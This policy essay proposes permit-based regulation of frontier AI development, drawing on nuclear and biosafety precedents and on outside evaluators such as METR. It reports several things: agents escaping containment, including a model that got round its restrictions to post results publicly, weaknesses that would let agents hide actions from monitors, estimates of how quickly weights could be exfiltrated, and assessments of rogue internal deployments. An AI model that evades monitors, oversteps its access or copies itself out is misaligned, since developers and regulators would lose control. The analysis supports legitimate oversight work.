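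A hold point tied to capability needs a measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit. They favour limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests:

*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)*

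Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every such token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements matter a great deal for the hypothetical run because reinforcement learning often improves reasoning and tool use. The regulator would also need direct tests of how well the agents attack computers.

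A model is easier to pause than a reactor. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, while saved weights do nothing until somebody loads them, although a thief could still copy them. The main cost of pausing is idle chips. At $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day, or $168 million for ten weeks of training. Four two-day pauses would add about $19 million, or 11 percent, unless the developer gave the chips other work.

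### A limited trial before wider internal use

After training, the developer needs another permission before the model can work on the company's own research. The best precedent is the experimental permit for a pesticide, which allows a limited trial to produce evidence for a later decision.

A trial can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff discovered such failures in a model built for long tasks only during limited, monitored use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access. In replays of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A regulator that relied only on the original tests could have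 missed the same failures.

The hypothetical developer might therefore get permission for 50 engineers to use the model for four weeks, without access to the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up a board and a team to supervise such decisions. They also want developers to tell selected staff and government agencies about a model's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins.

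Company policies cover this stage unevenly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the company's duties under Californian and European law, applies its risk assessment to internally deployed models only "in some cases". A separate permission for this stage would cover every model in the permit system.

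The law would also have to define where training ends and use begins. During a run, a developer may use a partly trained model to write training data for another model or to grade that model's answers. If the law treated this as training, a badly behaved model could influence its successors before anyone had approved it for use. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track these uses so that they can undo the effects, according to IT之家. With such records, the regulator could require permission whenever a model's output affects anything outside its own run.

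### New tools and longer tasks

Two months later, the engineers want the model to work on a task for a week instead of a day. They also want to give it access to the software that allocates the company's chips. Section 50.59 lets a reactor owner make minor changes alone but sends others to the regulator. An AI version could require approval for a change that would do any of the following:

- connect the model to a system or account that the safety case didn't cover
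- let it work for longer, or in more copies, than the developer has tested
- reduce what the monitors or staff can see
- let it affect its own weights, its monitors or the training of another model.

Giving the model a read-only programming manual would normally need no approval. Assigning it week-long tasks would need approval because they exceed what the developer has tested. Giving it access to the chips would also need approval, because that would connect it to a new system and might let it start a training run.

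This step only partly fits AI. Retraining can make a model more dangerous even if its tools stay the same, so the developer would also have to repeat a fixed set of safety tests after retraining and ask for approval if the results got worse. The Select Agent Program approved about four amendments per organisation in 2024, but a software company may change its agents' access many times a day, so most changes would have to go ahead without review. Inspectors could check a sample of the records.

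The developer would also have a weaker basis for comparison than a reactor owner, because an AI safety case might precisely describe the systems the model is connected to but not how the model will use them.

### Incident reports and stop orders

In the third week of the expanded trial, a monitor detects that an agent has reached a computer outside the permitted network. Under a rule like the one in the 2026 biology policy, the developer stops the work immediately and informs the regulator within 24 hours.

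That deadline looks achievable. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. A developer can also record an agent's actions in detail, whereas a laboratory worker may not notice an exposure. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping these records tamper-proof.

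The records can still have gaps. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. A careless competitor could save that money by not monitoring, which is a good reason to require monitoring by law.

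Reports should cover more than disasters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general claimed the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists six initial reports under the company's own framework for disclosing misalignment. The state and the company may be counting different things, so a reporting law would need to define clearly what must be reported.

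A stop order lets the regulator halt the work if the developer doesn't, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Developers already have much of what they would need to carry out such an order. For example, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. Under its guidelines, an affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alert in time.

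Stopping the hypothetical training run for an hour costs about $100,000, or less than 0.1 percent of its total cost, so a regulator could reasonably order a short pause on suspicion alone. An order lasting weeks would need stronger evidence. It should also specify which work must stop. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, so turning off every model at once could leave the company less secure.

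### How a model differs from a pathogen or a reactor

Frontier AI is in some ways easier to supervise than biology or chemicals, though containing the model itself is more difficult. The United States has at most about ten frontier developers, compared with hundreds of organisations registered for select agents and thousands of facilities in the EPA's chemical programme. The largest training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide.

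A model is a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 11 minutes. A stop order at the original data centre would not affect the copy. Biological rules already deal with hazards that nobody can recall, because pathogens also multiply. Unlike a pathogen, a large model needs costly chips to run, and its developer can make copying slower. If data could leave the storage system at only one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, giving staff time to notice. This protection has to be in place before training begins.

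A model in internal use is also harder to isolate than a virus. A virologist can study a virus inside a sealed cabinet, but a coding agent needs access to the company's code. Strict isolation is more practical during training, and OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Once staff begin using a model for practical work, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system controls.

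In 1976, biologists could use weakened bacteria in place of some physical containment. Nobody can yet measure a model's alignment as precisely as biologists could measure how many of those bacteria survived, so an in-house agent should still have only the connections its task requires.

Unlike bacteria, a model can also search for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a way around its restrictions and post results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only internally. Earlier models had given up. A barrier that holds one model may fail against the next, so evidence about containment becomes outdated.

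Mock attacks on nuclear plants, which test how well guards would handle a human intruder, are a partial precedent. OpenAI similarly has its strongest models attack its training environment. But METR (2026) warns that further training might make models better at evading monitors, and that evaluators can't rule this out with the usual pre-release tests. To rule it out, they need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

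The possible damage is harder to limit too. A tank can't release more chlorine than it holds, so a regulator can estimate a worst case. No physical quantity sets a similar limit for an AI system. Engineered influenza poses much the same problem, and governments regulate research on it anyway. A developer can limit the damage from ordinary mistakes by capping the money, computing power and number of copies available to an agent, but an agent that escapes might get around these caps.

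### What outside evaluators have found

Few people can judge this evidence, even with full access. METR has done much of the early work. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, a document similar to a safety case. The review drew on unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees (METR, 2025). In spring 2026 METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It concluded that none severely undermined the main claims of a later sabotage report (METR, 2026), which suggests that a safety argument can hold up under a serious outside test.

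METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

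The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. They could withdraw from it without public notice and remove unpublished information about themselves. METR acknowledges that because it needed good relations with the companies, it was selective about which removals it challenged.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the pilot review that exposed the gap in monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A legal inspection system should include a return visit to check repairs.

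Confidentiality was a bigger problem at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's research and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details could help other developers move faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason to limit publication, but not to withhold the evidence from a government inspector.

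Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October under a separate arrangement. They have company computers, office space and many internal tools, and they can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove information in certain categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes its findings, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

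Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

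Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can see internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. Its critics have the better argument on access, because staff may know about problems that nobody has put in a formal document.

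More evaluators would help, since even if ten developers each had six, the total would be only 60. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But companies also want to hire the people who can do it. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused.

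### Review times and the pace of new models

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI expects some outside assessments to last weeks or months. Models that have led Epoch AI's capability index have held first place for a median of only about seven weeks.

| Review or assessment | Length | Multiple of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology review in an emergency | 30 days | 0.6 |
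| EU consent for hazardous biological work in approved premises | 45 days | 0.9 |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 |
| Normal biology review | 90 days | 1.8 |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months | 2.5 |
| Review of a new reactor | 18 months | 11 |

An 18-month review is reasonable for a reactor that will run for 40 years, because it is less than 4 percent of that time. The same share of the seven weeks a model spends in first place is about two days. People keep using a model after it loses first place, so this comparison exaggerates the difficulty of fitting in a review. A developer could also submit its plans while preparing the data and equipment, so part of the review wouldn't delay training.

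The regulator's workload would still be a problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. If each model needed a 90-day review, the regulator would be reviewing about two of the company's models at any time. With ten developers at that pace, it would be reviewing about 21. With 18-month reviews, the number would rise to 130, and most of those models would be out of date before the regulator reached a decision.

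### Approving the process instead of every run

A regulator could reduce the number of reviews by approving the way a company conducts its training. The EU's rules for contained biological work partly do this, because the authority must decide sooner on hazardous work in premises it has already approved. Aviation provides another precedent. Kierans and colleagues explain that a standard for aircraft software requires documentation and traceability throughout development, which lets authorities audit the process as well as the finished program.

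An AI regulator could similarly examine the barriers around the training cluster, the monitoring system, the records and the people who can stop a run. Many of these stay the same from one run to the next. METR's *November 2025 progress report* set out a plan to assess each company periodically as a whole, so evaluators have already begun to work this way. Companies may also agree on common standards for their processes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

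Still, a company can follow an approved procedure and miss a serious danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima, which found that formal compliance had coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A procedure that is adequate for one model may also fail for a more capable one. Approval of a procedure should therefore expire after a fixed period and cover only models up to a stated level of capability.

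Process approval could then replace individual permits for most runs, but not for the most hazardous ones. The hypothetical run would still need its own permit because its agents practise finding security flaws. If the developer later trained the same model to write clearer reports, without giving it new tools, that run could start under the approved process, and an inspector could select its records for an audit.
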